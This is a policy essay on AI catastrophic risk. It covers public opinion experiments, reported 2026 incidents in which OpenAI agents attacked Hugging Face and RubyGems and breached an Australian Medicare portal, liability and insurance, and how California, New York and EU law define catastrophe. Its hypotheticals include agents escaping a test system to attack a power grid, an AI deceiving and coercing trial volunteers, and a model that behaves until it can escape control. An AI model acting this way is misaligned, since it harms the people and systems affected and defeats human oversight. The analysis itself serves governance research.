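Some critics have worried that focusing on extinction would mean neglecting people AI already harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public risk assessment, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that described talk of existential risk as fearmongering and urged attention to present dangers instead.

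Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated existential and immediate risks. The measures varied between studies and included whether AI could cause the harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

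Headlines about extinction strengthened people's belief that AI could cause it, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. It disappeared in the next, larger experiment. In another experiment, extinction headlines slightly strengthened the belief that AI could cause immediate harms.

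Participants in the third experiment also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally. This fits the research on numbing, though a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate extinction as thousands of times worse than job losses.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that worrying about one harm makes people worry less about another, at least just after they read a few headlines. They could not measure what happens in a legislature or a funding agency, where time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the distraction argument remains open for institutions. A senator who worries equally about extinction and biased hiring software may still have to choose which one to schedule for a committee hearing.

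### Focusing events

Governments often act after a focusing event, a sudden and visible disaster that moves an issue up the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines such an event as rare, harmful or revealing the possibility of greater harm, and affecting a particular place or community. The public learns of it at almost the same time as policymakers, so officials have little chance to manage it quietly.

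An event draws attention, but a law also needs a proposal and willing politicians. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described problems, policies and politics as separate streams that must meet while a policy window is open. Advocates therefore draft bills in advance and wait. A bill has the best chance if it fits the disaster that occurs, so a law passed after a hospital is hacked may protect hospitals but not the power grid.

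An existential catastrophe cannot be the focusing event that prompts laws against it, because nobody could legislate afterwards. Smaller accidents and warnings have to prompt those laws instead, and the events of 2026 tested whether they could.

### What three episodes in 2026 led to

AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a service on which developers share AI models. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 11 September that the agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months earlier. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) describes a November forum at Harvard where scholars used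 the Hugging Face attack as a concrete case for discussing how government should respond, though they reached no settled answer.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules. Officials had a date, a public system and a company to hold responsible, and they reacted strongly to a breach that had done little direct damage. The three-month delay shows how a potential focusing event can fail, because the government could not have responded if it had never heard of the breach.

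The third episode was a warning from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc reports that he called their safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, but not fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which means making such a system reliably do what people intend.

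The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that Coxon's post, which warned of extinction, drew more than 100 million views within days. Such messages had done poorly in earlier tests. Congress reacted within the week. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI.

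Republican leaders, whose party controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had four more working days before the November election, and its speaker had scheduled a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. Some members privately disliked the select committee because it might compete with existing committees for jurisdiction. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals and the attention were there, but the people who controlled the agenda were unwilling to act on them.

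The White House responded outside Congress. On 19 September, President Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force" and an AI czar but promised not to hinder the industry, and on 29 September companies signed a voluntary accord with him, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Rubenstein (2026) argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* on 23 November that, unless Congress acted, states had a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens.

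Three episodes are too few to establish a rule, especially when they come from two political systems. Australia's government normally has a majority in the lower house, while a US bill must pass two chambers and survive a possible veto. Still, the American record suggests that Congress did not act for reasons other than a lack of public fear. Concern was high, the warning was famous and several proposals were available, but congressional leaders had other priorities and faced an election in which AI was not among voters' top issues.

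### Critics of the alarm

Other observers thought Congress had reacted too much. Wimbish and Dayen, writing in the left-leaning *American Prospect*, called the mood "mass panic" and considered it a terrible setting for making policy. They suggested that the companies' new interest in slowing down might have more to do with their heavy spending than with safety. Shortly after Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public that year, citing events around safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and suggested that the largest firms should be free to coordinate it.

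Suspicion is reasonable when a company proposes a remedy that would help itself. Permission to coordinate could protect the largest developers from competition, whatever their motives. What Coxon gained is less obvious, since he gave up his shares in Anthropic and left the industry. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan was also unlikely to help the company's image. Their forecasts could still be wrong. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

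Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, objected to rushed legislation for a different reason. He considers AI a tool with separate uses in medicine, communications and defence, and would rely mainly on the laws that already govern each field. This approach works better for attacks on infrastructure than for dangers in a general-purpose model, which may arise before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

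Lind cites Trump and Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as agreeing that existing law is adequate, but only Trump's statement supports that view. Trump said that the existing justice system could deal with bad uses of AI. In the post that Lind quotes, Khan wrote that the government "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". She wanted prosecutors to use their current powers against companies that release dangerous or unvetted products, without waiting for Congress. Such enforcement could deter a company whose agents break into a health portal. It would be a weaker deterrent against extinction or an entrenched regime, because no independent prosecutor would be left to bring the case.

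## Can liability, courts and insurance stand in for regulation?

People injured by a company can enforce existing law, as prosecutors can, by suing it under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to take care before anyone gets hurt. If this worked for AI, governments could leave safety decisions to the developers, who know most about their own systems.

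### How liability deters

Steven Shavell set out the standard economic model of liability, which *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) summarises. A company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the company pays for any harm it causes, so its own expected cost is the same, and it chooses the level of care that minimises that cost. For example, suppose a company's factory has a 10% chance each year of a $50 million spill, and a $1 million valve would cut the chance to 4%. The valve saves $3 million in expected damages, so the company buys it even if no regulator requires it.

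Under negligence, the more common rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. This gives companies a reason to meet that standard, but not to ask whether they should be doing something so dangerous on such a scale.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. AI developers know more about their systems than officials do, which favours liability. Running costs may favour it too, because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators have to write and enforce rules every year. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes that lawsuits may therefore suit very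 unlikely events better. But that saving is worth little if the company could never pay for the harm or if nobody could sue.

### When the loss is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) adds this limit to the calculation. If y is the company's assets and q is the chance that a victim sues, the company minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

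Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay at most $1 billion. A safety measure that cost $5 billion and halved the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but reduce the firm's expected liability by at most $500 million, so the firm would not pay for it if liability were its only concern.

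| Possible loss, at a 1% chance | Expected harm | Most the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $242 billion (the grid attack costed earlier) | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Extinction, counting American lives only | $48 trillion | Nothing |

The last row is zero because no court or claimant would survive, which makes q zero whatever the law provides. An entrenched regime would produce the same result by controlling the judges. Courts can sometimes make up for a low q by raising damages. Shavell shows that if only one injurer in four pays, an award of four times the harm restores the incentive. But no multiplier works when q is zero or when the firm has already lost everything.

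Executives also want to protect their reputations and stay alive, motives that are not included in the model. But a person who risks everyone's life bears only a tiny share of the loss.

In Shavell's model, companies need no regulation if they could pay in full for the harm they cause and would always be sued for it. When liability gives them a somewhat weaker incentive to take care, rules and liability work best together, because the rule sets a minimum and the threat of lawsuits pushes the most dangerous firms beyond it. When that incentive is very weak, liability adds nothing to the rule. Liability may therefore still help with a grid attack, but not with extinction. However, the model assumes regulators know how much harm companies might do on average and how far care would reduce the chance of it, and nobody knows either for advanced AI.

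### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues before the harm occurs needs standing, the right to bring the case. In a US federal court, this means showing an actual or threatened injury, a connection between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling would help.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) shows how hard it is to sue over an injury that has not yet happened. Lawyers, journalists and others who regularly spoke to people abroad challenged a law that allowed the government to monitor foreigners' communications. They argued that the government was reasonably likely to intercept theirs. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. It held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a speculative chain of possibilities. The government would have had to target their contacts, use this law rather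 than another, obtain a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the communications, and catch the claimants' own conversations.

The claimants had also taken costly precautions against surveillance, but Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Supreme Court Finds Lack of Standing to Challenge Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* reports that the Court did not consider these costs "fairly traceable" to the law. In a footnote, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, so the test is less absolute than it sounds. Still, a claimant who feared extinction by AI would have to defend a longer chain of events with less evidence. People who fear entrenchment have a further problem, because a government that secretly watches its citizens also hides the evidence they need to show standing.

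Claimants who wait until they are injured have standing to sue, but they must still prove what caused the injury. If cancer occurs near a polluting factory, the owner is liable only for the cases the factory caused. Shavell defends this limit because a company that paid for everyone's cancers might have to stop useful production. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, though, deepfakes, job losses and surveillance come from many sources, and no single source would have caused the collapse alone. Claimants must usually also sue within a few years, which is a problem if the damage takes decades to appear.

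Some contributions to AI risk are too indirect for any court to hold the contributor liable. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a company that advances the frontier of AI and so leads its rivals to move faster and take less care. Weil does not think courts could hold that company responsible for what the rivals then do.

In a negligence case, the claimant must normally show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Developers that publish warnings about catastrophe would struggle to claim it was unforeseeable, although they might not have foreseen the particular way it happened. The claimant must also identify a precaution the company should have taken. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil points out that this is difficult when nobody knows how to make the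 AI system safe. Courts are also unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built the model at all, just as after a car crash they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger.

### The end of the world in court

Judges have already heard claims that a machine might destroy the Earth. The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator near Geneva, operated by the European physics organisation CERN. A few critics feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would grow instead of evaporating. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes their attempts to stop it in court. A Swiss lawsuit failed because CERN has immunity by treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons.

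Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued, arguing that US agencies that had helped fund the collider should first have prepared an environmental impact statement. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the federal role was too small. Johnson notes that Gillmor took the scientific dispute seriously but suggested that it belonged in politics.

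Wagner lost his appeal in 2010. The court ruled that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury that gives standing, as quoted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). Even if it were, the judges reasoned, the missing statement had not caused the danger, and a ruling against the US government would not stop a machine that CERN controlled.

German judges considered the substance of a complaint about CERN in more depth. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government, as a member of CERN, to press for lower collision energies. Germany's constitutional court accepted that the state must act on a lower probability of harm when the potential harm to life is greater, and that an apocalyptic outcome must be practically excluded in light of current science and technology (BVerfG, 2010). It still refused to hear her complaint. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher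 will end world* (2010), the judges found her "unable to give a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. The few scientists who shared her fear claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while most considered the danger impossible. In 2012 an appeal court in Münster found no evidence to doubt CERN's safety reports (*German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2012).

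A claimant worried about AI would have better scientific support than an isolated warning, because a quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more. But the BVerfG also held that judges should not decide scientific controversies for the government, and that a claimant must show the state has done nothing or something obviously inadequate. A government with almost any AI safety law could contest such a claim.

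US courts can order someone to stop an activity merely because it is dangerous, though they seldom do. Johnson's best example is a 1946 dispute in Kentucky, where a coal company's mining threatened to send a landslide onto a railway. The experts were evenly divided, and the trial judge thought a slide would hit a train only by an improbable coincidence. The appeal court reversed the decision, writing that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

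That reasoning appears to favour anyone who alleges a large enough disaster. Losing the planet will always outweigh delaying an experiment, so the outcome depends on whether the allegation is serious. The Kentucky judges knew how landslides work, but a judge has to rely on experts to assess a claim about a collider. Johnson writes that the experts in the collider dispute feared either for their careers or for their lives. Judges are also supposed to ask whether an expert's theory is testable, but here the claimants wanted to prevent the test.

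### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk when their systems cause smaller harms. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and a few hundred fall ill. They could recover ordinary damages for their injuries, and the court would add punitive damages for the much worse outcome the developer had risked.

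On the AXRP podcast, Weil gave illustrative odds for such a system: a one in 10,000 chance that it would kill a million people, and a one in a million chance that it would wipe out humanity. With eight billion people alive, those odds imply 8,100 expected deaths, or $81 billion at $10 million a life. But the developer pays only if a near miss occurs. If a near miss had a 10% chance of occurring, the award would have to be about $810 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. A firm worth $100 billion could not pay that, and damages too large to collect are the problem the proposal is meant to solve.

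Weil would therefore require insurance. According to a talk description from the Berkman Klein Center, the required cover would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. But Weil told AXRP that existing policies seemed to stop at around $10 billion. The original paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion.

The scheme is attractive because officials do not need to know which precautions work. A developer that saw a one-in-a-million chance of extinction might decide on its own to wait six months for better safety tools. For this reason, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil would also accept regulation, as long as it did not block lawsuits.

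The most dangerous systems might never produce a near miss. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control, and concedes that governments would need other tools if near misses were unlikely. Developers might also eliminate the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil replies in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that punitive damages should be highest where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. The principle is sensible, but to apply it a court would need to know how the small harm and the large risk are related.

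Juries would also have to estimate the size of the risk. Weil thinks their errors would matter little if the awards were right on average. But nobody can check whether the average is right, and small absolute differences in the estimated probability can change an award enormously. A jury that put the chance of extinction at one in a billion instead of one in a million would cut that part of the award from $80 billion to $80 million.

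American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 for basing punitive damages on the chance that an injurer escapes liability, but Weil acknowledges that courts did not adopt the idea. Weil also wants judges to treat training some AI systems as abnormally dangerous, as they do using explosives, so that strict liability would apply. State legislatures could make both changes to tort law, but the scheme would then depend on the same politicians who have been reluctant to regulate.

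### What insurers can and cannot price

Insurers have money at stake before anyone is hurt, and they can demand precautions in return for cover. To set a premium, they normally want a record of past losses, customers whose losses are independent, and a limit on the total loss. An insurer covering 10,000 houses, each with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of burning down, expects about ten fires a year and will rarely see more than twenty. If one event could burn all the houses at once, the average number lost per year might be the same, but that event would ruin the insurer.

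AI catastrophes are hard to insure because they have no loss record and because a flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insurers often exclude such risks. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, which could include a successful attack on a power grid. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

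In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurance makes customers safer. Insurance can easily make them less careful, because they have less to lose from an accident. Insurers counteract this with inspections, deductibles, safety conditions and higher premiums for riskier customers. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures prevent more harm than the reduced care causes.

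Trout sees the most potential for insurance in covering rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders rather than customers, since customers can avoid a dangerous product. A company that couldn't pay the damages has little reason to insure against them, so a legislature would have to require it to. The company would then pay for part of the risk each year through its premium, which it could lower by being careful. Trout cites research finding that compulsory insurance improved outcomes in cases of environmental damage.

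For frontier AI, Trout recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophe, preferably through one specialised insurer that the main developers own jointly. A developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the research. The proposal deals with accidents, so it leaves out much of what concerns regulators. Trout writes that "insurers will never replace the police", and a government that uses AI to entrench itself would not buy insurance.

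### Inventing a loss history

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests a substitute for missing records. In the simplest insurance model, the total loss over a period is X = Z<sub>1</sub> + … + Z<sub>N</sub>, where N is the number of disasters and each Z is the cost of one. If a disaster happens every 50 years on average and costs $20 billion, the expected loss is $400 million a year. But the analyst has to know what counts as a disaster, and the paper argues that there are many possible AI disasters that no one has thought of.

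Under one proposal, one team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and underwriters, the insurance specialists who price risks, would separately estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise. The US Treasury already asks insurers for something similar. In 2024 it gave them the time, place and wind direction of an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and asked for their likely losses.

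Those insurers knew which Atlanta buildings they covered and how caesium contaminates them. An underwriter assessing a scenario in which an AI system escapes control has much less information, and any probability they estimate would still be a judgement. Vivid details can also make a scenario seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues expect careful underwriting to temper both exaggerated fears and complacency. Underwriting the scenario could help even if nobody sells a policy, because regulators would see which steps a disaster depends on.

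### When the state takes the top layer

Governments have stepped in before when private insurers could not cover the worst case. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of federal money to $60 million of private insurance for a nuclear accident, and capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced the federal layer for large reactors with an industry pool. Operators now carry $500 million of private cover for each site, and if an accident costs more than that, they all contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. Beyond that they owe nothing, and Congress has promised to consider how to compensate victims. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan cost well over $100 billion, far more than the pool would cover. The pool does give each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, as would the jointly owned insurer that Trout wants for AI.

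Insurers began excluding terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required them to offer cover and committed the government to share large losses. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, an insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. With $1 billion in such premiums and a $700 million loss, the insurer would pay $300 million and the government $400 million. The scheme stops at $100 billion of losses a year across the industry, which is 1% of the losses in a $10 trillion catastrophe.

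A similar scheme for AI could pay for a severe but repairable attack on infrastructure. But developers who expected a rescue might be less careful, an effect Trout calls charity hazard. A government that agrees to pay for the largest losses has a financial reason to prevent them. The United States does this for nuclear power through a federal commission that licenses and inspects reactors, regardless of how much insurance their operators hold.

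## What do current AI laws count as a catastrophe?

Several governments now require the largest AI developers to plan for a catastrophe and to report certain accidents, though no US law requires AI developers to be licensed as reactor operators are. To write these rules, the governments had to define "catastrophe".

Few lawmakers had tried to define an AI catastrophe when the legal scholar Noam Kolt wrote *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). He found that proposals such as the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the European Union's draft AI Act dealt mainly with immediate risks, such as biased lending, and much less with rare disasters affecting a whole society. He doubted that companies would fill the gap, since they do not pay for harm spread across society.

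Legislators have since filled part of this gap. The EU added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act before adopting it in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. But these state laws are about sudden disasters. They hardly cover the slower ones Kolt also worried about, in which AI manipulates public information, distorts a society's values and destabilises its political institutions.

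### California's definition

Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (New York Law Journal, 2025). The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

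- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

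Fifty-one deaths is a very low threshold compared with the tenth of humanity that some researchers use, but the definition covers only a narrow range of events. It also has no higher tier, so a developer has the same duties whether it foresees 60 deaths or human extinction. Nothing in the definition depends on how long the damage lasts or whether people could recover. The definition easily covers the decisive catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes, in which one system escapes control, but it does not cover the accumulative kind.

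SB 53 applies to developers that have used, or plan to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All developers covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

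Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against the large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just reached the revenue threshold. A developer can create a catastrophic risk without breaking this law, as long as it follows its own framework and is honest about it. In practice, the definition mainly determines which dangers a company has to assess and write about.

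### New York's copy

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and exclusions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York will be somewhat stricter in other ways. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write further rules. Illinois defines reportable incidents in the same words as California and New York but also requires outside audits, which those states dropped.

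### A grid attack under the American definition

Suppose AI agents escape from a company's test system, break into a power grid's controls and cause a blackout in which 200 hospital patients die. This is a catastrophe under SB 53 because nobody directed the agents and the deaths came from one incident.

Now suppose a criminal gang causes the same blackout. A model finds weaknesses and writes the malicious code, but the gang's members choose the target, check the results and decide when to cut the power. On an ordinary reading, the cyberattack clause does not apply, because people supervised the operation. The weapons clause does not cover computer code. The model also did not evade the gang's control, since it did what the gang wanted. If the gang had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, a lawyer might argue that the model evaded its developer's control, but it would be more natural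 to say that the gang evaded it.

Many real attacks would fall between these two. The statute does not define meaningful oversight, so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a gang member approving four of the thousands of steps that agents take over a weekend. An investigator would also need to know how closely the attackers had watched their agents, which the attackers have no reason to reveal.

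The definition inconsistently covers a model that helps someone make a nerve agent but not one that helps someone shut down a power grid, even if the same number of people die. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, makes this harder to explain because it warns that hostile states could use AI to attack power grids. It also justifies the listed acts by saying that each once required an expert. Its example is a model that writes the code for a virus, but the same reasoning applies when a person asked for the code. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

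The narrower wording is defensible because a clause on "helping" with cyberattacks could be hard to apply. Programmers routinely ask models for code, and security staff look for the same weaknesses as attackers. Several large developers already voluntarily assess the danger of their models helping with cyberattacks, but a developer could stop without breaching SB 53 if it published the change to its framework and a justification within 30 days.

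Much of the cost of a blackout is lost business, and it is unclear how much of that a court would treat as property damage. SB 53 also doesn't define "single incident", so twenty attacks on different utilities that each did $100 million of damage would exceed the threshold only if a court treated them as one incident.

### A slow change of regime

If a government spent ten years using AI to watch its opponents, spread propaganda and identify disloyal officials, the result would meet almost none of the American criteria for a catastrophe. There might be no single incident and no deaths. The loss of free elections is not property damage, and officials would be supervising the systems throughout.

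The exclusion would also apply if the federal government did these things lawfully, and a regime that is entrenching itself can often change the law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The US Constitution limits how far states can regulate federal operations, so California had little choice about some of this. Still, the Assembly committee lists the exclusion among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Its analysis also mentions that people who control powerful AI might use it to suppress dissent, a danger the definition does not mention.

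If unsupervised armed drones running on a frontier model killed 60 protesters, the killings would meet the definition unless they were lawful federal activity. They would not meet it if an officer was directing the drones.

### The European definition

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. This is, roughly, a risk that is specific to those models' capabilities, can spread widely through the products built on them, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act sets no minimum number of deaths, and the harm need not come from a single incident. It presumes a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American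 threshold.

Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could be $600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

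The act's definition is too general for engineers to work out what to test. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks their models might pose.

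The gang's attack on the grid clearly falls within this scheme. Cyber offence in the Code includes enabling large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure and making them easier for malicious people to carry out, so it does not matter who directs the attack. It is less clear whether the attack would have to be reported. The act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible", and engineers can usually restore power. But a single death also counts, so a blackout that killed a hospital patient would qualify.

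The rules only partly cover entrenchment. One of the Code's four risks is harmful manipulation, which means using AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. This would include a regime's propaganda, and according to the Code it could undermine democratic processes. Surveillance is not one of the four, although a provider could identify it as a further risk to fundamental rights, and the Commission could object if the provider ignored an obvious danger. The act separately bans particular uses of AI, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and many governments would describe surveillance of their opponents as national security. The act's duties on models fall on the companies that supply them, so those duties can restrain a government only through its suppliers.

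*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | No fixed number |
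| Grid attack by unsupervised AI | Covered above the minimum | Same | Covered |
| Grid attack directed by people | Probably not covered | Same | Covered |
| Slow entrenchment of a regime | Not covered | Same | Manipulation covered, surveillance uncertain |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
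| Enforceable from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

### Why legislators prefer harm they can count

The usual argument for a numerical threshold is fair notice, since a company should be able to work out in advance what the law requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's complaint that New York's original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Companies had also pressed her to soften the bill.

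Numerical thresholds also make a law easier to enforce. A prosecutor can prove that 51 people died in an explosion. To prove that AI had left a society less able to correct its mistakes, the prosecutor would need a theory of social decline that a court would accept and a way to separate one company's contribution from everyone else's.

A narrow definition also limits the burden on companies whose models pose little danger. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that a law that defines the models it covers broadly will regulate fairly harmless ones, but that a narrow definition may miss some dangerous ones. The same trade-off applies to defining harms. If a law counted every fraud or insult produced with a chatbot as a catastrophe, developers would spend their time on paperwork and officials would struggle to find the reports that mattered.

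Vague definitions could also help a government entrench itself in power. Under a law against AI that "destabilises society", it could investigate any developer whose chatbot helped its critics. A definition based on the number of deaths would be much harder for officials to abuse in this way.

Narrow bills are also easier to pass. CSIS finds that the strictest proposals failed while more modest ones became law. To reduce opposition to SB 53, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm. Supporters could fairly argue that the governor might have vetoed a broader bill, as he had SB 1047, and that it would then have produced no reports.

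Officials can count deaths after a disaster, but SB 53 requires a developer to decide beforehand whether there is a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50. The law does not give a probability, so companies could disagree about whether a 1-in-10,000 chance is material. Developers therefore still have to estimate unprecedented risks, a difficulty the definition was meant to avoid.

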